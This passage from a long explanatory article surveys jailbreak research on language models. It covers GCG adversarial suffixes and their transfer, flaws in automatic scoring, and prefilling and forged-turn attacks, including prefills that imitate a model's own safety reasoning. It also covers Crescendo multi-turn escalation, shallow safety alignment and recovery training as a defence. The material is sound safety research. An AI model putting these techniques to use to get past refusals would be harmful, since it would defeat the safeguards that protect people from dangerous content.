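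When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request. Small changes, such as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, got answers to nearly all of them.

These figures are all from 2023, and the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions tested dated from March of that year. The team told the companies about the attack before publishing it and expected the printed examples to stop working.

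### What the suffix added to a plain request

On GPT-4, the instruction to start with "Sure, here's" got answers to 13.1% of the requests (about 51), and the better Vicuna suffix got answers to 34.5% (about 134). The single suffix is a fairer comparison than the ensemble, which reached 46.9% with four attempts, though choosing the better of two suffixes after the test still favours GCG a little.

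The searched suffix therefore did something that asking for the same opening did not. The gap doesn't show whether the suffix made the opening more common or made the model more willing to help after it, because either change alone could produce these success rates.

GCG and the plain instruction may also overlap. One GCG suffix contained a readable request to restate the first sentence using "Sure", which resembles the plain instruction. On Pythia-12B, an open model, the plain instruction succeeded nearly every time, and GCG only matched it.

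### Why longer searches transferred less well

Optimising a suffix for longer could make it worse at attacking other models. In the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, the loss fell steeply in the first half of the search and then levelled off. Success on black-box models rose in the first half but declined in the second.

Zou and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of overfitting, in which a search adapts to details of the models it uses. Early in the run, many swaps lower the loss substantially, and some of them exploit tendencies that other chat models share. Later gains are smaller, and the search may find them in peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco, replacing a token that was useful on GPT-4 with one that helps only on those two.

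The main transfer results may come from a point where transfer had already begun to fall, because the team kept the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps. Stopping earlier might have given higher rates. An attacker would have to find the best stopping point by trying suffixes on the target model, since the loss on the source models keeps falling slightly even as transfer declines.

### How the scoring changes the result

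It is easy to overcount GCG's successes, because the search optimizes for an agreeable opening and the model may still refuse afterwards. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) notes that standard automatic evaluators often count an answer as a success when it begins with "Sure" and then explains why the request is illegal.

Many studies have used an even simpler rule, which they trace to the GCG paper. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, and as a success otherwise. The list that Wan and colleagues used has 37 entries, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". This rule would therefore count a helpful answer as a refusal if it happened to contain the word "never", and would count nonsense as a success if it contained none of the listed phrases.

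Wan and colleagues measured how much this matters by applying eight automatic evaluators to the same answers. They ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one author labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. The labeller found 48 successes, a rate of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The phrase list gave rates of 6.7% and 6.3%. It missed 7 of the labelled successes and counted 27 answers the labeller had rejected, so about 40% of the successes it counted were false. The labelling guide includes an example of a failed attack in which the model agrees to a bomb-making request and then gives a recipe for a sauce.

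The gap in percentage points can be much larger when the attack works more often. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored answers to AdvBench requests both by checking for refusal phrases and by having GPT-4o judge whether each answer was harmful. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, the success rate was 93.3% by refusal phrases and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was 68.7% and 39.9%. GPT-4o's judgments are imperfect too, but differences of about 30 points are too large to ignore.

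A model can also comply but answer a different request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a universal suffix optimised on 25 harmful requests. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not refuse but wrote about unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. A judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 gave them averages of 0.049 and 0.026 on the requests used in the search. A phrase list would probably have counted many of these answers as successes. The same method worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging 0.28 on new requests.

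Phrase lists sometimes underestimate an attack's success. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that suppresses refusal by altering the model's internal activity, which made most answers harmful. The phrase list put its success rates at 76.5% and 83.1%, lower than six of the seven other evaluators did. A long, compliant answer can easily contain a phrase such as "is not", which the list counts as a refusal.

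Evaluators more sophisticated than the list also disagree with each other. On the GCG answers, Llama-3 appeared more vulnerable than Llama-2 when judged by OpenAI's moderation tool (7.7% against 3.5%), but less vulnerable when judged by a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark (1.9% against 4.4%). The human labels showed almost no difference. The moderation tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, and the classifier had missed many answers to requests for misinformation. GPT-4o with written criteria for harm matched the human labels most closely, missing 9 successes and wrongly adding 8. These comparisons rely on one person's labels, and another labeller might have judged some answers differently.

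This does not affect the 2023 exact-string rates, because checking for an exact string requires no judgment about harm. The behaviour rates are less certain because they rely on a phrase list, whose error depends on the model and the attack. No fixed correction would turn them into the rates a careful reader would have found.

### Re-tests on newer models

Published results for GCG vary widely, even for the same model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists success rates from five papers for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. It attributes the spread mainly to the randomness of the search, but some of the spread comes from comparing different tests. The 88% is the GCG paper's figure for a universal suffix on the requests used to find it, while the same paper reported 56% for suffixes made for single requests.

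The amount of searching also matters. Three re-tests from 2025 and 2026 evaluated far fewer candidates than the 256,000 in an original run, as the table shows. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) used 240 requests from HarmBench, and the other two used AdvBench.

| Re-test | Model | Candidates per search | Scored by | Success rate |
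|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20,000 | GPT-4o | 62.6% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 20,000 | GPT-4o | 39.9% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 20,000 | GPT-4o | 4.0% |
| Wan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6,400 | one person | 4.2% |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6,400 | one person | 5.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 12,800 | language model | 8.3% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 12,800 | language model | 3.3% |
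| | Qwen3-32B | 12,800 | language model | 4.2% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 12,800 | language model | 2.9% |

The low success rates on newer models may reflect short searches as much as strong safety training, which is a reason to doubt that developers have largely solved the problem. GCG's success rate on Llama-2 was 56% in the original test of single requests, but 4.2% with a fortieth of the search and stricter scoring, even though the model's weights have not changed since 2023. Llama-3, a generation newer, resisted the attack no better than Llama-2 under the same conditions.

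Tan and colleagues concluded that larger models are harder to attack. Their three models fit that pattern, but they came from different developers and had different safety training, so the test cannot isolate the effect of size. GCG had low success rates against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in two separate re-tests. Its success rate against that model rose from 4.0% to 12.3% when the requests were for harmful code.

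Longer or improved searches have given higher success rates on some recent models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used Faster-GCG, a modified version of the algorithm, on all 520 AdvBench requests. Adding a suffix raised the success rate from 1.5% to 56.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 6.5% to 38.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, but the rate with a suffix reached only 9.8% on Google's Gemma-2-9B. The Qwen3-8B rate is nearly seven times what Li and colleagues found for the same model, though the requests and scoring also differed.

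Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran GCG for 150 steps on 50 AdvBench requests and scored the answers with HarmBench's judge. The attack succeeded on 54% of requests with Llama-2-7B and 28% with Llama-3-8B. The paper calls the models both pretrained and safety-aligned, so it is unclear how much safety training the attack had to overcome.

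All of these experiments directly attacked open-weight models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not update the 2023 figures for transfer to commercial models. Tan and colleagues say that attacks from current versions of GCG still transfer weakly between model families, but they did not measure this.

A low success rate for GCG also doesn't mean that a model resists jailbreaks in general. Li and colleagues tried 26 other attacks on the same four models. One of them, ReNeLLM, uses a language model to reword and disguise the request in at most five rounds. It succeeded on 80% to 85% of requests to the three Qwen3 models and on 63% of requests to GPT-OSS-20B, compared with GCG's 2.9% on GPT-OSS-20B.

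## Putting words in the assistant turn: prefilling experiments

A GCG attack can fail because the model never writes the affirmative prefix or because it writes the prefix and then refuses. Prefilling always supplies the prefix, so the success rate measures only how likely the model is to comply after it.

### Who can prefill

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can prefill. Developers who use a model over the internet can prefill only if the provider's programming interface (API) allows it. They send the API a list of messages labelled by role. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the last message sent to its API has the assistant role, the response continues directly from that message's text. Models that don't support prefilling return an error.

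Anthropic's newest models are among those that don't support prefilling. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers that prefilling returns an error, as it did on Claude Fable 5.1, and to put instructions in the system prompt instead. Claude Opus 5 already had the same restriction, according to the *Migration guide* for the first Fable 5 model. An older guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, recommended prefilling for ordinary purposes such as skipping introductions, enforcing an output format and keeping a role-play character consistent.

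Other providers still allow prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a beta setting that forces the answer to start with the developer's text, and a related setting for supplying reasoning text. Huawei Cloud's model-hosting service offers prefix completion, according to a page updated in August (Huawei Cloud, 2026). *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a page about LiteLLM, a software library for using several providers, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting the feature, though this can be true only of Anthropic's older models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), from January, also names Alibaba Cloud among the services that let users set the start of a response.

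A provider that allows prefilling can still run filters on requests and answers. People who run an open-weight model themselves can turn those filters off, which leaves the model's own refusals as the main safeguard.

### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested how well those refusals hold up against prefilling. They tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models from six providers, including the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and 4, GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.7 families. Their main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful requests and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

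An "uncensored" version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote most of the prefills, producing five variants of each kind for every request. Some prefills contained only an agreement to help. Others imitated internal system messages, cited invented scholarly sources on the topic, or started a set of instructions for the model to finish. A few disrupted the text, for example by reversing it or inserting emojis.

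Two automated judges then read the request and the model's continuation, but not the prefill, so an attack got no credit for harmful text the attacker had supplied. One judge scored how much the response would help someone cause harm, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the other labelled it harmful or not. In the main results, an attack counts as successful only if the response scored at least 4 and was labelled harmful.

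For each kind of prefill, a request counted as answered if any of the five variants worked. An attacker using all 23 kinds therefore had 115 attempts per request. As a baseline, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill and divided the responses into 23 groups of five. They compared the best kind of prefill with the best group of five, so both results benefited equally from being chosen afterwards.

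The paper examines six large, recent models most closely. Without prefilling, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most often, while DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful response to 83% of requests at least once in 115 tries. The best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and the ordinary chat version of Qwen3-Next, but only about 32% for the reasoning version, Qwen3-Next Thinking. When an attacker could try all 23 kinds, the success rate was close to 100% for every model except Qwen3-Next Thinking, where it was 75%.

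Prefilling could add little to attacks on some of the older or weaker models. Most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, and the small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, already answered many of the requests at least once in 115 attempts without prefilling. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they were less safe.

### How much agreement alone achieves

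The rates near 100% are for an attacker with 115 attempts and many different openings, so they do not show that a model will help whenever its answer begins with "Sure". Averaged over the six models, generic agreement, which promises help without naming the task, succeeded on 19.6% of requests. Agreement that named the task, the equivalent of "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", succeeded on 47.1%. The imitation system messages did best, at 73.7%, followed by invented citations (67.5%) and unfinished instructions (67.3%).

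These averages allow five attempts per request, so the second factor is lower for a single attempt. Generic agreement works at least once in five attempts on 19.6% of requests, which means a single attempt works between 3.9% and 19.6% of the time on average. The rate is 3.9% if each of those requests is answered in only one of the five attempts, and 19.6% if each is answered in all five. For agreement that names the task, the range is 9.4% to 47.1%.

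GCG's usual target also names the task. If a suffix always made these six models produce such an opening and had no other effect, the attack would get substantial help on about 47% of the ClearHarm requests with five attempts. On the rest, the models would agree and then refuse, or give too little help to count. A low success rate for GCG on a recent model therefore doesn't prove that the search failed to produce its target.

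The more successful prefills also do more than agree to the request. An invented citation makes the answer look like scholarly writing, and an unfinished list of instructions gives the model a format to complete. Their success shows that the right text in the assistant turn can overcome refusal, but not that agreement is the cause. Success also varies greatly between models, with the unfinished instructions working on 96.1% of requests for one of the six models and 11.7% for another.

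### Reasoning models

With a reasoning model, an attacker can insert text at the start of the reasoning or at the start of the final answer. Struppek and colleagues normally chose the reasoning. In successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 reasoning models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the reasoning typically contained harmful content, but the final answer was often a refusal. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning often contained well-organised instructions or working code, which anyone running the model can read. The high success rates for these models therefore do not show how often the model complied in its final answer.

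When the researchers prefilled GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the model usually explained briefly why OpenAI's rules disallowed the request and then refused. Together, the 23 kinds of prefill succeeded on only 25% of requests. When the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section and prefilled the final answer instead, the rate rose to at least 99%. This suggests that much of the model's resistance came from reasoning before it answered, though the two tests also differed in which section was prefilled. Some newer Qwen models largely ignored an inserted end-of-reasoning marker and reasoned anyway.

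An attacker can also use a prefill to imitate the model's own safety check. GPT-OSS usually begins with a short analysis of whether a request is allowed, so the researchers wrote a prefill that imitated this analysis and wrongly concluded that the request was allowed. This prefill succeeded on 92.2% of requests. A similar imitation of Qwen3-Next Thinking's reasoning succeeded on 54.8%, or 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short after the prefill. Reasoning protected these models against standard prefills, but much less against prefills that imitated their own reasoning.

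### The quality of the answers

A prefill might get past a refusal and still leave the model less capable. To measure this, Struppek and colleagues prefilled answers to two sets of harmless questions, the mathematics problems in MATH-500 and the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems. With its reasoning section left empty, almost every kind of prefill lowered that score by between 10 and 54 percentage points, including 17.4 for the imitation system messages and 37.7 for the invented citations. Its score on the science questions fell by 14.8 points on average.

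Most of this loss probably comes from skipping the reasoning. The imitation safety analysis, which let the model reason, lowered scores by only 4.8 points on mathematics and 4.1 on science. It also led to longer harmful answers, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the standard prefills. Both versions of Qwen3-Next lost little or nothing on mathematics under most prefills.

The researchers also compared prefilling with abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. With five plain attempts per request, the abliterated version of GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers to 98.3% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6% and Qwen3-Next Thinking to 78.2%. GPT-5.2 then compared pairs of harmful answers from the two methods for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answer better in 86.9% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, but rated the abliterated model's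 answer better in 85.8% of pairs for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, but they expected most to be, because the models are generally accurate on harmless questions. The requests were also mainly for general information, so the results may not apply to technically difficult tasks, where losing the reasoning would matter more.

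### Models with and without safety training

If safety training changed only the first few tokens of an answer, models with and without it would behave alike after a long enough prefill. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on AdvBench with different numbers of prefilled tokens in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. They used Vicuna-13B as the safety-trained model and Wizard-Vicuna-13B as the model without it, and concluded that safety training did not help against prefilling.

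The choice of models limits what this comparison can show. The two models come from separate fine-tuning projects, so they may differ in more than safety training. Zou and colleagues' tests had also shown that Vicuna's refusals were already weak.

Other results in the same paper suggest that safety training can have some effect beyond the opening. With six prefilled tokens, Vicuna-13B gave harmful answers to 91.3% of the AdvBench requests, according to an automated judge. The rate was 27.1% for Llama-2-7B and 17.7% for Llama-2-13B. Llama-2 often refused even after the inserted agreement, most likely because its safety training was more thorough, although the experiment didn't isolate that cause. The measured rate also depends on the scoring method. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 73.1% when scored with a list of refusal phrases but 22.9% when scored with the automated judge.

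Xue and colleagues also found that sample questions and answers placed before a harmful request could make a model refuse after it had begun to agree. Without examples, Vicuna-7B complied with 92.5% of harmful requests after the prefill. When the sample answers were plain refusals, it complied with 93.7%. When they began with agreement and then switched to refusal with a word such as "however", the rate fell to 15.2%. The examples that switched to refusal also made most of the tested models refuse many harmless requests.

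### The same words in two places

Prefilling could succeed because of the words it adds or because they appear in the assistant turn. To compare these explanations, Li, Zhen and colleagues put the same text either at the end of the user turn or at the start of the assistant turn. A language model wrote the text by rewording each harmful request as the start of a train of thought about how to carry it out. A stronger version added praise for the question and a promise of good steps to follow.

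The experiments covered 32 open-weight models and five sets of harmful requests, some of which already contained jailbreaks. Adding text at the end of the user turn raised the average success rate by 5.0 percentage points when the models answered without reasoning and by 2.8 when they reasoned first. Putting the same text at the start of the assistant turn raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. The most extreme case was ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, where a response prefix raised the rate from 0.6% to 96.5%.

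This is a controlled comparison in one respect, because both inputs contain the same tokens. Only the order differs:

- In the user turn: request, added text, marker that opens the assistant turn.
- In the assistant turn: request, marker that opens the assistant turn, added text.

Moving the marker changes whose words the added text appears to be, puts that text immediately before the tokens the model generates, and determines whether the model writes its own opening. The model can still begin with "I cannot" when the text is in the user turn, but not when it is in the assistant turn, because the opening is already there. Shallow safety alignment would therefore produce a large gap between the two placements even if the model gave no special weight to words labelled as its own.

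Li, Zhen and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. The first is that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful text in the user turn, but usually not to examine harmful text already in their own turn. The second is that a model attends most to the latest tokens, which are the attack text under prefilling and template markers otherwise. They present this second argument as a simplified proof, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions that the latest tokens dominate and that the attack text pushes the model towards harm more than the markers do.

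The gap also depends on which part of the output is judged. The table gives average rates for nine reasoning models on SORRY-Bench, with the stronger version of the text. An output counts as harmful overall if either its reasoning or its final answer is harmful.

| Position of the added text | Harmful reasoning | Harmful final answer | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user turn | 6.7% | 8.5% | 11.8% |
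| Start of the assistant turn | 26.0% | 16.6% | 32.5% |

Moving the text roughly quadrupled the rate of harmful reasoning but only doubled the rate of harmful final answers. The reasoning figures may be somewhat too high, because the judge sometimes labelled reasoning unsafe when it merely discussed a harmful request before the model refused.

Reasoning again made GPT-OSS-120B safer. With the stronger response prefix, it gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of AdvBench requests when it didn't reason and to none when it did. Struppek and colleagues also found fewer unsafe responses with reasoning, though their rates were much higher. They made up to 115 attempts per request and used a wider range of prefills.

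Li, Zhen and colleagues also tried response prefixes on commercial models through the providers' APIs. The table gives the success rates on AdvBench.

| Model | Request alone | With the response prefix |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text completion | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat prefix | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
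| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The low rates can have different causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supported prefilling, so its 3.5% is evidence that it mostly refused even after the inserted text. For the models without a documented prefilling feature, the researchers used the same message format as for Claude. If an API treats the inserted text as a finished message and opens a new assistant turn, the model writes its own opening and the test no longer measures the second factor. Grok's API sometimes blocked the request with an error from a separate safety mechanism.

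### Forged earlier turns

An attacker can also forge a completed assistant turn. Many chat APIs receive the whole conversation with each new message, so a developer can include an assistant message that the model never wrote. In the pancake example, the forged message might agree to provide a recipe, and the user's next message might only ask the model to go ahead. Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, proposed this as a jailbreak and demonstrated it on a Gemini model that generates images.

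In prefilling, the model continues an answer that has already begun. After a forged turn, the model begins a new turn and chooses its first token. A model whose safety training affected only its opening tokens could still refuse there, so shallow safety alignment does not by itself explain why a forged turn would work.

Duan and Qian call their explanation asymmetric safety alignment. Developers train a model on many harmful requests in the user turn and reward it for refusing them. The assistant messages in the training data are mostly examples of good behaviour, so the model gets little training to recognise that text labelled as its own could be harmful or forged. On this hypothesis, the model scrutinises its own messages less than the user's, and may follow a harmful instruction in an earlier assistant message that it would refuse from the user.

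The paper proposes this hypothesis but does not test it. Its abstract claims a much higher success rate than for attacks through the user turn, but the results section shows only a few sample images, without success rates or a comparison. The discussion and conclusions section reads "Work in progress".

Li, Zhen and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis but don't settle it, because their comparison changed both the role and the position of the text. A better test would place the same harmful text in an earlier turn, labelled as the user's in one condition and the model's in the other, and then have the model begin a new answer. *The Self-Correction Illusion* changes only the role marker, but its text is a false sum, so it is evidence about how models correct errors, not about whether they refuse. None of these studies ran this test with harmful requests.

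Even a clear difference in such a test would not settle what "trust" means. In genuine conversations, a model that agrees to do something usually does it. A model could learn this pattern and continue from a forged agreement without separately judging whether its earlier messages are reliable.

### Building on what the model really wrote

In multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo, the model writes all of the assistant turns itself. The attacker starts with a harmless question and moves towards the real request in small steps, referring back to the model's earlier answers. Against the model that must not discuss pancakes, the attacker might ask how eggs thicken a batter, then which batters people fry in a pan, and finally what quantities go into the thinnest one. Duan and Qian describe a related attack on image generators, Chain-of-Jailbreak, which builds a forbidden image through a series of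 small edits.

In a Crescendo attack, the model itself writes every assistant message. A forged copy of the same conversation would have the same effect, but a forger can also insert messages that the model would almost never write. A Crescendo attacker needs the model to comply at each step. If, hypothetically, it complies with each of four steps 80% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of attempts, even if the model would refuse the final request 99% of the time when asked directly.

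Rules about prefilling cover only some of the ways an attacker can use the assistant turn. An API can reject a request that ends with a partial answer and still accept invented messages earlier in the conversation. According to Anthropic, the API for Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer edits earlier messages and then sends back the reasoning that followed them. Removing the reasoning clears the error, so this check does not guarantee that every assistant message is genuine. A stricter check could guarantee that, but it would not stop Crescendo, which does not alter the model's messages.

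## Why refusal weakens after the first tokens, and training against it

The success of prefilling is consistent with shallow safety alignment, the idea that safety training makes a model very unlikely to start with an affirmative prefix but does little to change what it would write after one. Qi and colleagues tested this by comparing safety-trained models with their base models, then retrained one model to refuse partway through an answer.

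### How much training changes each token

Their comparison uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At a given point in an answer, let P(v) be the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, and Q(v) the probability that the base model gives it. Then:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

The result is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and large if the safety-trained model gives high probability to tokens to which the base model gives low probability.

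In a simplified example where only two tokens are possible at each point, the model trained never to discuss pancakes starts its answer with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.98 and "Sure" with probability 0.02. The base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, so the KL divergence is about 1.09. Training has barely changed the model's predictions after "Sure, here is a pancake". The trained model gives "recipe" a probability of 0.9 and "mix" 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.85 and 0.15. The divergence there is about 0.01, a hundred times smaller than at the start of the answer.

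To run this comparison on real models, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers, which a safety-trained model would rarely write. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 answer the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, then computed the divergence at each token of those answers for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. In both models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5.

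This curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Qi and colleagues note that earlier research found a similar decline in ordinary chat, where safety wasn't at issue. Some decline is expected because two models have less room to differ once the context narrows down the next word, as it does for any competent model twenty tokens into a pancake recipe.

Qi and colleagues tested this consequence directly by prefilling the safety-trained models' turns with the first tokens of the GPT-3.5 answers. As they prefilled more tokens, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

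### A refusal inserted into a base model

They also ran the experiment in reverse by taking a base model with no safety training and starting its answers with the opening words of a refusal. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without an inserted opening, and to 2.1% when its answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot". Less definite openings had less effect, and with "I apologize" alone the rate was 14.4%. The longer apology reduced the Gemma-7B base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

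Text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give the refused help, and the base models had evidently learned this in pretraining. A developer can therefore make a model look safe in ordinary testing by training it to begin with a refusal. The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, but the claim that developers actually use it in training rests on the KL and prefilling results.

### Why training leaves the gap

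Qi and colleagues trace the gap to the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. People write these answers, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer followed by a refusal, so the refusals in the examples begin at the first word.

Reinforcement learning could in principle fill the gap by penalising harmful answers that the model writes itself. But once the model has learned to refuse immediately, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what would follow one. If the pancake model opened with "Sure" once in 10,000 answers, a training run of 100,000 answers would give it about ten chances to learn what to do after that opening.

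Fine-tuning provides further evidence. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, a known way to remove a model's refusals. The training changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of an answer. The share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, and to 87.9% after six.

They then repeated the full fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. A strong penalty on the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest kept the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 86.2% with the weak penalty on every token. Protecting the opening was enough to preserve most refusals of plain requests, as one would expect if those refusals depended on the opening. Without a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, the 4.6%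 rose to 29.1%.

### Recovery examples

If the gap comes from missing examples, developers can write them. A recovery example is a training example whose answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. For the pancake model, the answer might read "Sure, here is a pancake recipe. Mix two eggs with I cannot discuss pancakes." The mid-sentence switch is ungrammatical, so people and models are unlikely to produce such text unprompted.

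To make one, Qi and colleagues took a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and kept the first k tokens of the harmful answer. The training loss has two parts:

loss = 0.2 × average of −log P(r | x, first k tokens of h) + 0.8 × average of −log P(y′ | x′)

The first part falls as the refusal becomes more likely after the harmful opening. The harmful tokens are only context, so the model isn't trained to produce them. In the second part, x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the original model's answer to it. This part keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from drifting.

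Half of the time k was zero, which gives a normal refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100, so that the model could not learn to refuse at one fixed point. The safety data contained only 256 requests, each with two answers. Qi and colleagues had no access to the data that Meta had used for Llama-2, so they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat further.

Afterwards, the divergence from the base model was much higher over the later tokens of harmful answers. Attack success rates changed as follows:

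| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

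The prefilling tests used HEx-PHI requests. In a varied-sampling attack, the attacker samples answers under many randomness settings and keeps the most harmful one, hoping that the model will sometimes fail to open with its usual refusal. This attack changes neither the prompt nor the assistant turn.

Recovery training helped less against an attacker who could change the weights. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still brought the retrained model to 55.2%.

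### Why GCG kept more of its success

Recovery training cut prefilling's success rate by more than 90% at every prefill length tested. It cut GCG's success rate by about half on HEx-PHI and by 71% on AdvBench. On HEx-PHI, GCG succeeded slightly less often than a five-token prefill against the original model, but more than six times as often against the retrained model.

By the two-factor decomposition, if a suffix only made the model write an opening like the prefilled ones, GCG could succeed no more often than the retrained model complies after such an opening, which was at most 4.5% of the time. GCG's success rate on the same requests was still 18.4%, so about three-quarters of that success needs another explanation.

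One possible explanation is the suffix itself, which stays in the context while the model writes the rest of its answer. The recovery examples contained harmful openings but no adversarial suffixes, so the retrained model may have learned to start refusing after "Sure, here is" when those words follow a plain request, but not when twenty strange tokens come between them and the request. The suffix could cause this by changing how the model represents the request internally.

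The openings may also have differed. The prefilled text came from GPT-3.5's harmful answers, whereas GCG aims for an affirmative prefix. A model under attack may comply after some other opening. Bach and colleagues' experiments bear on the first possibility. They applied recovery training to Llama-2-7B-Chat themselves. When they prefilled the AdvBench target strings, which are affirmative prefixes of the kind GCG aims for, the retrained model gave harmful answers to only 0.8% of requests. If Qi and colleagues' model behaved similarly, the wording of the target cannot explain the GCG success rate of 19.0% on AdvBench.

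Part of the difference may be due to the greater effort put into GCG. Qi and colleagues ran a new GCG search against the retrained model, so the attack could adapt to its defences, while the prefills stayed the same. They also ran each search ten times, because some runs fail, and reported the average of the best three. An attacker who tried many kinds of prefill, as Struppek and colleagues did, might have found some that still worked.

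Another difference was that the GCG tests used Llama-2's official system prompt, which stresses safety, while the prefilling tests left it out because prefilling generally succeeds more often without it. This favoured prefilling, so it cannot explain why GCG had the higher success rate.

Bach and colleagues' own GCG tests make the size of the remainder uncertain. They ran five searches per model and averaged all of them:

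| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AdvBench requests | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0% | 51.0% |
| After recovery training | 0.8% | 1.6% |

In this test, recovery training removed nearly all of GCG's success. Averaging in the failed runs does not fully explain the difference from Qi and colleagues' 19.0%, because five rates that average 1.6% add up to 8%, so no single suffix can have worked on more than about 8% of requests. The studies also differed in other ways that could matter, such as the number of searches, the separate retraining, and the use of human scorers instead of GPT-4. Five runs are also a small sample for an attack whose success varies so much between suffixes. On the original model, GCG's standard deviation was 42.9 percentage points, so some suffixes must have worked on most requests and others on very few.

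The first row of the table supports the idea that a suffix can do more than supply an opening. Inserting the target prefix got harmful answers to 23.0% of requests, while suffixes averaged 51%, so at least one suffix must have reached that rate. Unless the two tests differed in some other way, such as the system prompt, that suffix either made the model more likely to comply after the target prefix or led it to comply after different openings.

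### Longer prefills and later fine-tuning

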